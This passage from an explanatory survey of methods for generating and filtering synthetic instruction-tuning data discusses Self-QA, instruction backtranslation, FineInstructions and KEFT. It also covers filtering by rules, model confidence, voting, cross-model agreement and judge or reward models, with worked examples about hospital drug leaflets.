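K is the document (the "knowledge"), Q is the question and A is the answer. A₁, A₂ and so on are the answer's tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the vertical bar means "given". The generator chooses each token based on the document, the question and the tokens it has already written. The prompt for this stage tells it to answer thoroughly without changing the key information in the text, and to avoid phrases such as "based on the above article". Self-Instruct has no K, so the facts in its answers have to come from what the model learned in training.

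The third stage removes examples that break these rules. Zhang and Yang found that the generator still wrote "this" in questions and mentioned the article in answers, and that a program could not read some of the output. Their filters delete such examples or repair the format. Like the filters in Self-Instruct, they check only form and do not compare answers with the document.

With ten questions per document, the generator has to run eleven times. Zhang and Yang note that the generator could write questions and answers together in one run, but warn that the output might exceed the length limit and the answers might be less detailed and accurate.

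Zhang and Yang's worked example uses a short record about DXM, the company they worked for. The record lists the founding date as April 28, 2018, the former name as Baidu Financial and the headquarters as Haidian District, Beijing. The generator writes questions about when DXM was founded and where its headquarters are, and copies the answers from the record. Zhang and Yang then trained BLOOM-7B, an open model, on examples generated from several domains. The trained model gave the right district when asked "Where is DXM?", while ChatGPT put the headquarters in Hangzhou.

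That is the only comparison in the paper. Zhang and Yang report no benchmark results, do not say how many examples they generated or removed, and do not show how BLOOM-7B answered before training. BLOOM-7B had been trained on nearly the same question, whereas ChatGPT had to answer from memory. The result shows that a student model can learn a fact from generated examples, but not how often this happens.

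The record lists a former name, so the business presumably existed in some form before its "founding date". The statement "DXM was founded on April 28, 2018" matches the record, but it could mislead someone who wants to know how old the business is.

### Whether the documents guarantee correct answers

Zhang and Yang list a "correctness guarantee" for Self-QA in their comparison table. That guarantee holds only if the source is true and current, everything in the answer is supported by the source, and the question keeps its meaning without the source.

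They effectively concede that the source can be wrong, warning near the end of the paper that the data can contain biases and errors and that it is crucial to supply accurate and comprehensive knowledge. A hospital's files might include two leaflets for the same drug, written ten years apart, with different doses, and an answer taken from either would be grounded. In *EmbGen*, Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues (2026) try to resolve such conflicts with a pipeline that collects what different passages say about the same thing and has the generator produce a single consistent description. This removes the contradiction but leaves the choice of dose to the generator, which could pick the old one.

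Trusting the source completely can even push out correct knowledge. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphGen*, break documents into statements and treat each one as certainly true. They then test whether the student knows it. The student sees n paraphrases of the statement, which it should accept, and n negations, which it should reject. Its loss is

−(1/2n) × [Σ log P(yes | paraphrase) + Σ log P(no | negation)]

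A student that gives the expected response with a probability of 0.95 has a loss of about 0.05. If the probability is only 0.05, the loss is about 3. The pipeline can write more questions about statements with a high loss, because these look like gaps in the student's knowledge. But if the source is a 1970 atlas that gives Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, a student that has correctly learned "Dodoma" will have a high loss on that statement, and the pipeline will write questions that teach it the wrong capital.

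The second condition is that answers stay within the text. Putting K in the prompt makes supported answers more likely, but the generator can still draw on its training and give unsupported ones. Self-QA's prompts add to this risk. The DXM record has only four short fields, yet the generator must write ten varied questions from it, and some may require an evaluation. For example, the record does not show whether Haidian is a good location for a finance company, and the answer prompt does not give the generator the option of declining.

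An answer can also be fully grounded in the leaflet but omit one of its warnings, such as the one about liver disease. A pharmacist might therefore reject an answer even if pharmacists wrote the source.

Banning "this" and "these" catches only the obvious failures of the third condition. Patel and Raffel criticise earlier document-based datasets for questions like "What club does Helen like?", which makes no sense unless the reader knows which Helen. That question contains no banned word, but a reader can see that something is missing. A question that omits a necessary condition but still looks complete is more dangerous. Suppose a leaflet gives a limit of 4 grams a day under the heading "Adults", and the generator produces the question "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?" The source is correct and supports the answer, but the example now seems to apply to children too.

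One remedy is to include the context in each example. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) add details such as the company's name or the story's title to each generated text. In their preliminary experiments, leaving these out lowered the student model's accuracy. For examples written from a hospital leaflet, the details would be the drug, the patient group and the leaflet's date.

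Small failure rates also add up. If the three conditions held independently for 98%, 95% and 90% of examples, all three would hold for about 84%. The lawyers' audit of Hu and colleagues' data showed that real pipelines can do better, but Zhang and Yang did not measure how often Self-QA's examples meet all three conditions.

### Using human text as the answer

A pipeline can avoid invented answers by using human-written text as the answers. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023) took passages from the web and had a model write only the instruction that each passage would answer. The term "backtranslation" comes from machine translation, where developers create training data by having a model translate human-written sentences into another language.

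"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" started with 3,200 pairs of instructions and answers written by people. The researchers trained a LLaMA model on these pairs to predict the instruction from the answer, then used it to write instructions for about 502,000 web passages. A second model, trained on the same pairs to answer instructions, rated each new pair on a five-point scale. The researchers trained an improved model on the best pairs and used it to rate all the new pairs again. The strictest cut-off kept 41,821 pairs, about 8%.

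The largest of the original LLaMA models, with 65 billion parameters, was then trained on these pairs and the 3,200 originals. In comparisons scored by GPT-4, its answers beat those of text-davinci-003 on 83.7% of 805 prompts. Models of the same size won 62.7% when trained on 1,000 carefully selected human examples and 71.8% when trained on 9,000 human examples.

Without the rating step, adding more web passages did not improve the model. Human-written passages were evidently not enough to make good training data, because much web text is poor and many of the generated instructions did not fit their passages. One of the authors labelled 250 of the pairs by hand and considered only 20% high quality.

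The win rates measure preference, and Li and colleagues did not check whether the passages were true. The trained model scored 59.0% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, up from 54.8% before training. But the original model scored 63.4% when it saw five sample questions first, so it already had the knowledge to do better than 59%. Much of the gain may have come from learning how to respond to an exam question.

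The method also doesn't target a particular domain, since the passages came from a general sample of the web. A hospital could use its own documents instead, but paragraphs from a drug leaflet rarely read like a reply to a patient, and the student model learns to write like the passages.

### The same idea at the scale of pretraining

*FineInstructions* extends the approach from thousands of examples to more than a billion. Patel and Raffel wanted to train a model on instructions and answers from the start, in place of ordinary pretraining. They collected about 21.5 million questions and requests from real users of search engines, forums and chatbots, and turned about 18 million of them into templates. One template reads "What effects does ___ have?", with a note that the blank takes a medical or psychological condition.

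A search model matches each document with six question templates that the document has the information to fill in and answer. A small language model then fills in the blanks and finds the answer in the document. To save time, it writes only the first and last words of a long passage, and a program copies everything in between. At least 80% of each answer must come directly from the document. This rule limits the model much more firmly than an instruction in a prompt would, but a 60-word answer can still contain 12 of the model's own words, and adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Finally, a judge model removes weak examples.

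To test the data, Patel and Raffel trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 300 billion tokens derived from the same collection of documents. The table gives accuracy on MixEval, a set of questions from many benchmarks, and on three of its parts, MMLU, TriviaQA and DROP. TriviaQA questions test general knowledge, and DROP questions are about a passage that the model can read.

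| Training text | MixEval overall | TriviaQA | MMLU | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0% | 20.4% | 28.0% | 13.6% |
| Questions and answers from an earlier method | 27.1% | 23.0% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | 20.9% | 45.2% | 38.0% |

The new format raised the overall score a lot but barely changed the score on TriviaQA, the test that depends most directly on remembered facts. The biggest gain was on DROP, where the facts are in the question. On a smaller collection of 23 billion tokens, the TriviaQA score rose from 3.2% to 13.2%. The models were tested immediately after this training. A developer would normally follow ordinary pretraining with instruction tuning, which might close part of the gap.

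Patel and Raffel argue that copying from human text reduces the risk of hallucinated content. It probably does, but it also preserves the text's errors and omissions. One of their examples comes from an email to a mailing list for people with insulin pumps, in which the writers argue about flossing. The pipeline matched it with the template above and produced the question "what effects does diabetes have?" The answer mentions gum disease, dry mouth (with the medical term misspelled, as in the email), tooth decay and tooth loss, but not the eyes, kidneys, nerves or heart. Those omissions made sense in an email about teeth, but they leave the answer to this general question seriously incomplete.

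A model labeled the templates by subject, and 10.4% of the instructions concerned medicine, compared with 0.58% for mathematics and 0.25% for code. A hospital could therefore extract more than 100 million medical examples, but it would still need a way to distinguish those based on clinical guidelines from those based on informal sources such as emails.

### Tests on small specialised collections

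Most organisations have far fewer documents than this. *KEFT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested generated questions on small collections and reported much fuller results than Self-QA. Its pipeline adds a first step in which the generator extracts short statements from a document, such as the fact that the Milky Way is a barred spiral galaxy. The generator then writes questions and answers from each statement without going back to the document, so if it extracts a fact wrongly, the question and answer will contain the same mistake. The researchers discarded only examples with an empty part.

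They made 50 examples from each document in three collections. One accompanied TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, one held Australian legal texts, and one held 231 announcements by Chinese companies. The students were LLaMA, Vicuna and ChatGLM, all with 6 or 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before training, and judged which were more consistent with the reference answers. These are the shares that ChatGLM won, where 50% means no change:

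| Training | TruthfulQA | Australian law | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents as plain text | 38.7% | 55.2% | 43.3% |
| Questions from an earlier method | 66.2% | 79.4% | 81.6% |
| KEFT questions, ordinary training | 76.8% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| KEFT questions, extra training objective | 87.7% | 89.7% | 90.8% |

The extra objective pulls the student's internal representation of a question towards the one the original model forms when given both the question and the relevant fact. This helped, but turning the documents into questions helped much more. Training on the plain documents made ChatGLM worse on two of the three collections.

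These win rates probably overstate how much the students learned. KEFT prompts for "concise and direct" answers, and a student that learns this style may match a reference answer more closely without learning any more facts. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) notes more generally that training on questions and answers can mix up learning facts with learning the format.

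A good control would be to train the student on questions from unrelated documents, and Han and colleagues did something close to this. They trained a model on rewritten versions of fictional stories and tested it on questions about those stories. Replacing half of the training text with questions about medical records improved the results, although the records have nothing to do with the stories. Questions about the stories helped more. So the benefit comes partly from practice at answering and partly from the facts.

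KEFT's most useful experiment for judging the guarantee varied only the generator, keeping the Chinese announcements as the documents and ChatGLM as the student. The trained student won 90.8% of comparisons with its untrained version when ChatGLM wrote the examples, but only 35.1% when Vicuna wrote them. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result to Vicuna's limited Chinese. Having a correct source therefore did not help when the generator could not process its language well.

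A stronger generator seems to add little when it can read the source text. Qwen-2.5, a better model, raised the win rate only from 90.8% to 92.1%. Han and colleagues similarly found that questions answered by a 70-billion-parameter model were only 0.1% better for training than those answered by an 8-billion-parameter one. In *KBAlign*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had much smaller models write their own training questions from a collection of texts, and got 90% of the improvement they got with GPT-4's help. This is an advantage over Self-Instruct, which relies on the generator's memory. A hospital that cannot send its documents to an outside company could use a small model on its own computers.

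### What the library leaves out

A hospital first needs source documents. It may have to buy a licence for a commercial drug reference before training on it, and its own treatment protocols may contain patient information. For some subjects, good documents do not exist, especially in languages such as Tajik.

The dataset also covers topics in the same proportions as the library. If 300 documents concern aspirin and one concerns a rare drug, ten questions per document give 3,000 examples for aspirin and ten for the rare drug. A maker can correct this by setting a quota for each drug, but must then write more questions about the rare drug from the same few pages. KEFT warns that generating too many examples leads to repetitive or incorrect ones.

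Generated questions and answers can also leave out parts of a document. In FineInstructions, most of the copied passages came from between 19% and 71% of the way through a document. A similar pipeline might rarely use a leaflet's warnings if they come at the end.

Patients also ask questions that no document answers. Templates based on real queries should bring the generated questions closer to what people want to know, but a template is useful only if some document can answer its question. On its largest document collection, FineInstructions used 4.3 million of its 18 million templates, so about three-quarters produced no examples.

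Other questions can only be answered by combining several documents. For example, one leaflet may state that a drug thins the blood and another that a painkiller can cause stomach bleeding, but neither mentions taking them together. EmbGen gives the generator related facts from different documents together. On the most varied of three collections, with 20 million tokens of training text, the model trained on EmbGen's data gave 88.9% more answers that were both accurate and reasonably complete than the model trained on data from the best competing method. On the two less varied collections it was only competitive, so the extra work is worthwhile mainly when a library covers many subjects.

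### What the student has to memorise

The generator has the document K in its context when it answers the question Q, so its answer A comes from P(A | K, Q). The student normally trains on the question and answer alone, so it has to learn P(A | Q) and store in its parameters any fact from K that it needs for the answer.

This takes a lot of repetition. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) describes a method that restates a small collection many times by writing about the relationships between pairs and triples of the things it mentions, much as a student might take notes on a textbook from several angles. Han and colleagues estimated how much generated text a model needs before it does as well from memory as the untrained model does when it can search the documents. For a model with 14 billion parameters it was 102 times the length of the originals, and for one with 1.7 billion it was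 813 times. (Their runs in this experiment stopped at about 50 times, so both figures are extrapolations.)

If the same ratios held for 2,000 drug leaflets of 5,000 tokens each, the larger model would need about 1 billion tokens of training text and the smaller one about 8 billion. That amount of computation is manageable. Han and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive run, with 700 million tokens, would take 18.5 hours on a single high-end chip running at full speed throughout. But nobody could check a billion tokens of generated text by reading them, and training on so many unfamiliar facts may have side effects.

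Questions and answers alone may not be enough either. In the main experiment with fictional stories, students trained only on generated questions, or only on rewritten documents, stopped improving before they caught up with the untrained model that could search. Students trained on a mixture of the two overtook it. Students trained on answers without explanations did poorly, which counts against the short factual answers in Self-QA's example and in KEFT.

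The student can instead see the documents during training. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) describes this method for questions about nuclear reactors. A search program adds as many as four passages, C, to each training question, Q, and the training raises the probability of the answer, A, given both, P(A | C, Q), instead of P(A | Q). The student then learns to use a text instead of memorising it, including when the search returns imperfect passages. The search program and the documents must also be available whenever someone uses the model.

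Zhang and Yang preferred storing the knowledge in the model to looking it up, because lookup requires a search system and the model has to assess whether the retrieved text is reliable. Later results favour doing both. Han and colleagues compared three set-ups with two models on three benchmarks, and the trained model with access to the documents scored highest in all six cases. On questions about long medical records, Llama scored 70.0% with search alone, 71.2% with training alone and 80.3% with both. Search also makes corrections easier. When the recommended dose of a drug changes, the hospital can replace one leaflet, whereas a model that has memorised the old dose needs new training.

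## Filtering by rules, by model confidence and by agreement

A generator makes mistakes even when it writes from good documents, so most dataset makers also filter what it produces. How much a filter helps depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of answers that are right before filtering, t the share of right answers that pass the filter, and f the share of wrong answers that pass. The share of right answers in the filtered data is then

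pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

In the Self-Instruct audit, 58% of the answers were valid. A filter that passed 90% of the valid answers and 40% of the invalid ones would raise that share to 76%. If it passed only 10% of the invalid ones, the share would be 93%.

The filter affects accuracy only through the ratio t/f. A filter that passes 9% of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones also gives 93% accuracy, though it keeps a tenth as much data. A maker who can easily generate more may not mind the loss. Raising accuracy from 58% to 99% takes a ratio of about 72. If t equals f, the filter only makes the dataset smaller, and if f is larger than t, it also lowers accuracy.

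A second filter can help only if it rejects some wrong answers that the first one passes. Two independent filters that each keep 90% of correct answers (t = 0.9) and 40% of wrong ones (f = 0.4) would together raise the share of correct answers from 58% to 87%.

### Rules

Rule-based filters check features a program can read directly from the text, such as length, duplication, format and banned words. They work well on malformed examples, such as those in Alpaca with stray text in the input field.

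Like Self-Instruct's filters, such rules pass an answer that names the wrong capital city as easily as one that names the right one. When the errors are false statements, t and f are therefore nearly equal, so a dataset that was 58% correct is still about 58% correct after filtering.

Keyword rules also remove good examples. Self-Instruct's ban on instructions that mention images would delete "Why might a doctor order an image of a patient's chest?", although a text model can answer it. A hospital that copied this rule could lose much of its radiology material.

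### Perplexity and token probability

A language model gives every token in an answer a probability, so one could treat improbable answers as suspicious. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested this by training T5 models, a family of open models from Google, on datasets with known faults. In each pass through the data, they recorded the probability q that the model gave to each of an answer's L tokens. Two of their scores were

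average probability = (1/L) × Σ q

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ ln q)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. A single surprising token changes perplexity much more than it changes the average token probability. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, their average is 0.68 and their perplexity is 3.4. Four tokens with a probability of 0.68 each have the same average, but a perplexity of 1.5.

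The researchers averaged each score over the training passes and ranked the examples from most to least suspicious. They graded the rankings by average precision. To calculate it, one goes down the list, notes at each faulty example what share of the examples so far are faulty, and averages those shares. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the share of faulty examples in the test. Average probability gave the best result on all three datasets:

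| Dataset | Source of the faults | Random ranking | Best ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Pool of Prompts | Inserted by the researchers | 50.0% | 84.3% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Left by people who compiled the data | 34.9% | 48.1% |
| Alpaca | Written by text-davinci-003 | 45.1% | 55.4% |

The inserted faults included blank answers and answers swapped between examples, which are much easier to detect than fluent mistakes. On Alpaca the method was only about 10 points better than chance. If 55.4% of the most suspicious half of the list were faulty, deleting that half would raise the share of good examples from 55% to 65% but would also delete about 41% of the good ones. Larger models did not help, since the smallest T5 gave the best Alpaca result.

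The results by type of fault are more encouraging, though the samples are tiny. On Alpaca's 14 factual errors, average probability scored 55.7%, compared with 29.8% for chance. On the 77 noisy examples, it scored 49.8%, compared with 48.4% for chance. Rules are good at finding noise, so they may complement confidence filters.

Any such score can favor common misconceptions because it measures how predictable an answer is. A model whose training data often recommends tilting the head back during a nosebleed will give that advice a high probability. The problem is worse when the generator scores its own answers, because it tends to write tokens to which it already gives a high probability. A correct answer about a rare drug may get a low score because the drug seldom appears in the training data. The filter would then remove good examples about the drugs that the hospital has trouble covering.

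Asking a model how sure it is doesn't reliably show whether its answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on hard science questions. Its ratings correlated with whether it was right at only 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. How often the model repeated its answer correlated slightly better, at 0.31, but with 50 questions the difference could easily be chance.

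### Agreement and rejection sampling

A filter based on self-consistency puts the same question to a model K times. If n of the answers agree on the most common one, the vote share is

C = n/K

The maker sets a threshold and keeps questions whose vote share reaches it. If eight out of ten answers are "Dodoma", C is 0.8, and the question passes a threshold of 0.5. DS²-Instruct uses this kind of filter as its final step.

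Filtering by agreement works when a model's guesses vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did when it gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. If guesses were spread evenly over 365 dates, the chance of five matching would be about 1 in 18 billion.

In rejection sampling, the dataset's maker draws several answers to each question from a model and keeps only those that match a reference answer. If the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, eight draws have a 94% chance of including at least one match. If it answers correctly only 5% of the time, the chance is 34%, so the filtered dataset contains a larger share of easy questions than the original.

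Matching the reference answer is weak evidence when there are few possible answers. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 90% chance of matching it at least once in eight tries. MeditronFO kept a multiple-choice question if any of eight answers matched the reference, so its student may have learned from some explanations that ended in a lucky guess. Requiring at least six matches would cut the chance of passing by guessing to 0.4%, but a question that the model answers correctly half the time would then pass only 14% of the time.

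Rejection sampling also depends on the reference answer being correct. If the reference gives Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, the filter will keep wrong answers and delete right ones. The best references come from a source other than the generator, such as an exam board's answer key, but many generated datasets have no such source.

### CoT-Self-Instruct

In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, have the generator write its own reference answers and then check them by voting. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, meaning the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The generator, Qwen3-4B, sees two human-written questions from a set of 893 hard reasoning questions and writes a new one of similar difficulty. It then solves the new question step by step and records a final answer that a program must be able to check, such as a number or a multiple-choice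 letter.

Next, the same model answers each new question several times without seeing how the question was written. The answer-consistency rule keeps the question only if the most common answer matches the recorded one. Yu and colleagues assume that if the two differ, either the recorded answer is wrong or the question is too hard. They argue that the recorded answer adds information because the model produced it while building the problem, when it had more context.

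For comparison, they tried an ordinary self-consistency filter, which keeps a question if the top answer gets at least half the votes, and a lowest-score rule, explained below. They then trained a student, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the answers in the dataset. The last column gives the student's average score on three mathematics tests and one science test, which was 36.1% before training.

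| Questions | Filter | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, with reasoned answers | None | 5,000 | 49.5% |
| Self-Instruct, with reasoned answers | Self-consistency | 3,467 | 53.6% |
| Self-Instruct, with reasoned answers | Lowest score | 2,254 | 54.5% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | None | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | Self-consistency | 4,034 | 55.1% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | Lowest score | 2,419 | 56.2% |
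| CoT-Self-Instruct | Answer-consistency | 2,926 | 57.2% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | Answer-consistency | 10,000 | 58.7% |

Every filter improved the student, even though it left fewer examples. With 893 examples in each set, answer-consistency filtering raised the score from 50.9% to 54.2%. More than half of the gain came from AMC 23, a set of competition problems, where the score rose from 62.2% to 72.3%. On the science test it rose only from 44.4% to 45.5%.

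Having the generator reason before writing a question and answer made the recorded answers far more reliable. The answer matched the vote on 2,926 of 5,000 questions with reasoning, compared with 646 without it.

Yu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with answers from a weaker model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They tried two filters on each of three sets of questions, and the effect ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 2.1. Filtering may therefore work less well when the voting model is weak. They did not check how many of the surviving answers were right in any of these experiments, so t and f are unknown. Because the same model wrote the answers and voted on them, a wrong answer that it gives consistently would pass the filter.

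Voting requires answers that a program can compare. Two good replies to a patient's question will almost never use the same words, so Yu and colleagues use the lowest-score rule for open-ended tasks. The generator writes only an instruction. A model then answers it several times, a reward model scores each answer, and the lowest score becomes the instruction's score. The idea is that a clear instruction should get decent answers every time. A request for a tweet about "the article" without the article attached might get one sensible reply asking for the text and several invented stories, so its lowest score would be poor.

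An earlier version of this rule applied one cut-off to all instructions, but reward models score some topics higher than others, so the filter changed the mix of topics. A hospital that had balanced its dataset could lose that balance. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by generating 32 instructions from each pair of seeds and keeping the best one.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained on preferences between its own answers to the 5,000 surviving instructions. Other models then judged how often its replies beat a rival's. Filtering raised the average win rate from 53.9% to 54.7% for CoT-Self-Instruct, from 47.4% to 49.1% for Self-Instruct and from 46.8% to 50.7% for instructions from real users. These small gains reflect the judge models' preferences and don't show that the answers became more accurate.

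Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Domain-Adaptive Post-Training for Multimodal Large Language Models*, found another way to check longer answers. Their generator takes an image and its caption and writes a question with two answers, one short and one with an explanation. A second model keeps the example only if the answers agree. Without this filter, the student's average score on biomedical tests fell from 58.3% to 44.4% or less. But the unfiltered students trained on only one of the two answers, while the filtered student trained on both, so the filter may explain only part of the difference. The method also discards every open-ended question, the kind most like a patient's request for advice.

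### When a model repeats its mistakes

Agreement filters fail when a model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a generator answers a set of two-option questions. It is right 90% of the time on half of them but only 20% of the time on the other half, because it has learned something false about those questions. Overall, 55% of its answers are right.

Suppose the maker draws five answers per question and keeps a question only if all five agree. On the first half, all five are right 59% of the time and almost never all wrong. On the second half, all five are wrong 33% of the time and almost never all right. The share of kept answers that are right is 0.59/(0.59 + 0.33), or 64%. The filter raises accuracy by 9 points but discards more than half of the questions.

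If the model gets the second half right only 5% of the time, the filter lowers the share of right answers from 47.5% to 43%, because the model now repeats its mistakes more consistently than its correct answers. Taking a majority vote without discarding anything can also lower accuracy. In the first example, accuracy would fall from 55% to 52%, because the vote replaces the occasional right answers on the second half with the usual wrong one.

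Real models behave like this on hard questions. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. They drew 50 answers per question, and some of the questions came from GPQA, the four-option science test. The table treats a vote share of 0.8 as the threshold of a filter:

| Model | Results that pass | Right before filtering | Right after filtering |
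|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 59% | 58% | 72% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of these models, so the filter removed little of its output, and 48% of what passed was wrong. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though they had each worded the prompt themselves. Some of these cases may be faults in the test, because a minority of GPQA questions look ambiguous or have a doubtful answer key.

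In this comparison, reasoning before answering improved both accuracy and the filter, and most current generators reason by default. Ding's only test of models trained to reason was a small check of three Claude models on 48 questions. Requiring at least 80% agreement raised accuracy from 63% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 58% to 64% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Some of the agreement was on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer kept the same content for only 35% of the questions. A dataset maker could detect such false agreement with little extra effort by shuffling the options between draws.

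Agreement is more informative when many answers are possible. On competition mathematics, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, the correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.31 to 0.59 for the GPT-4.1 family. On the four-option science questions, it was 0.20 to 0.38. A hospital might therefore do better to ask a model for a dose in milligrams than to offer it four doses.

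Agreement between answers is a much weaker sign of correctness on hard medical questions than on routine ones. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight answers agreed on 59% of questions in MedQA, the medical exam that DS²-Instruct used, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, which has expert-level questions, the answers were unanimous on only 29% of questions, but 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. A filter that works fairly well on routine questions could therefore keep mostly wrong answers to hard ones.

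Arguing with the model did not help much either. Telling it to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous votes tested. Showing it documents that contradicted its answer reversed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong votes on three benchmarks, and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Even at the best of those rates, deleting the reversed answers would lower the error rate only from 13.4% to about 10.5%.

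A strict threshold also removes many examples about rare subjects. If a generator answers a question about an obscure drug correctly on 70% of draws, five answers will all be right only 17% of the time. The hospital can keep generating questions until each drug has enough examples. But if the generator has learned something false about a drug, the examples that pass will repeat the error.

### When different models share a mistake

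Asking several models instead of one should help if they make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship for two models that judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept shares e₁ and e₂ of the false claims, the share that both accept is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. With independent errors, ρ is 0 and both accept only 1%. With a correlation of 0.36 they both accept 4.2%.

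The correlation of 0.36 is the average Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of open models from the same family. For pairs from different families it was 0.26, which would lower the shared errors in this example to 3.3%. Choosing a more accurate second model can help more than choosing one from a different family. A second model from the same family that accepts only 5% of false claims would lower the shared errors to 2.9%.

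Researchers trained small classifiers to read from each model's internal activations whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families changed the share of false claims that both models treated as true by less than one percentage point. With one type of classifier, the share was 9.8% for a same-family pair and 8.9% for a mixed pair. With another type, it was 8.4% for a same-family pair and 8.9% for a mixed pair.

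Another check can be run without knowing the correct answers. Each model judges a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about at least one. The check misses mistakes that are consistent, such as when a model accepts the false claim that nosebleed patients should tilt their head back and rejects the correct advice to lean forward.

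*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found even stronger overlap in multiple-choice tests, comparing 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models in general. Comparing models is therefore less likely to reveal the mistakes that better generators still make.

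In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The best single model was right on 90.5%. Panels of judge models have the same weakness, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which proposes giving less weight to votes from judges that tend to err together.

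Agreement between models can still be strong evidence that an answer is correct on some material. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of four models from different families was never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems. On 198 GPQA questions, the panel was unanimously wrong six times. The paper attributes four of those cases to real errors, each caused by a mistaken convention or shortcut that the models shared. A calculation can go wrong in many ways, so separate models seldom reach the same wrong number unless they share a false assumption.

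### When models agree against the answer key

Many models sometimes agree on an answer that differs from the reference. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks to twelve models from six providers. On 107 questions, all twelve models disagreed with the answer key, and on 94 of those, at least eight chose the same answer.

Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audited the keys to find out whether they or the models were at fault. The auditor saw each question, its options and its key, but not the twelve models' answers. A second reviewer, also a model, was told to defend the published key, and a complaint stood only if this reviewer rejected the key too. Complaints stood for 59 of the 94 questions, or 63%. The auditor also checked 60 questions that all twelve models had answered correctly and found no fault with their keys.

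When several models reject the same key, their agreement is useful evidence because the key and the models' answers come from different sources. A key that eight or more models reject is much more likely to have a problem than one chosen at random. One of the questions referred to a figure missing from the dataset, and in another a typing error had garbled the correct option.

Even when the key is flawed, however, the models can still be wrong. Of the 107 questions that every model missed, the two reviewers rejected the keys for 65 but called only 18 of those keys plainly wrong. They considered another 24 questions ambiguous or flawed, found an equally good alternative answer for 22 and judged one key out of date. On the 94 questions where the models agreed, the second reviewer's answer matched theirs only 45 times. Replacing the key with the models' shared answer would therefore be unwise.

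Answer-consistency handles such conflicts more safely, because it drops a question when the vote and the recorded answer differ. It would remove all 94 of these questions, 59 with doubtful keys and 35 whose keys passed the audit, a small loss from a dataset of 3,076. A hospital with a pharmacist available could instead have them review the 94 questions, which would take less than five hours at three minutes each.

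No clinician has checked the audit's verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 probably learned from much of the same text as the twelve models, so it may have rejected some correct keys because it shares their mistakes. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe the questions as needing review and have released them so that clinicians can decide.

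## Filtering by judge models, reward models and outside checks

Voting can't filter most free-text replies, so dataset makers often have a model read each example and score it.

A judge model is an ordinary chat model with a grading prompt. The prompt contains the instruction, the input and the answer, names one or more criteria, and asks for a number. A program then keeps the example x if

G(x) ≥ τ

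where G(x) is the judge's score and τ is a threshold that the maker chooses.

A reward model gets no written criteria. Its developers train it on pairs of answers to the same instruction, where a person or another model has marked the better one. It gives each answer a number r, and training adjusts those numbers so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

fits the recorded choices. An answer that scores 2 points more than its rival should win about 88% of the time. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. This makes reward models better at picking the best of several answers to one instruction, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Ultra, than at applying one cut-off to a whole dataset. They also reproduce the tastes behind the choices. If the people who compared the answers liked confident ones, confident answers will score well whether or not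 they are true.

### AlpaGasus

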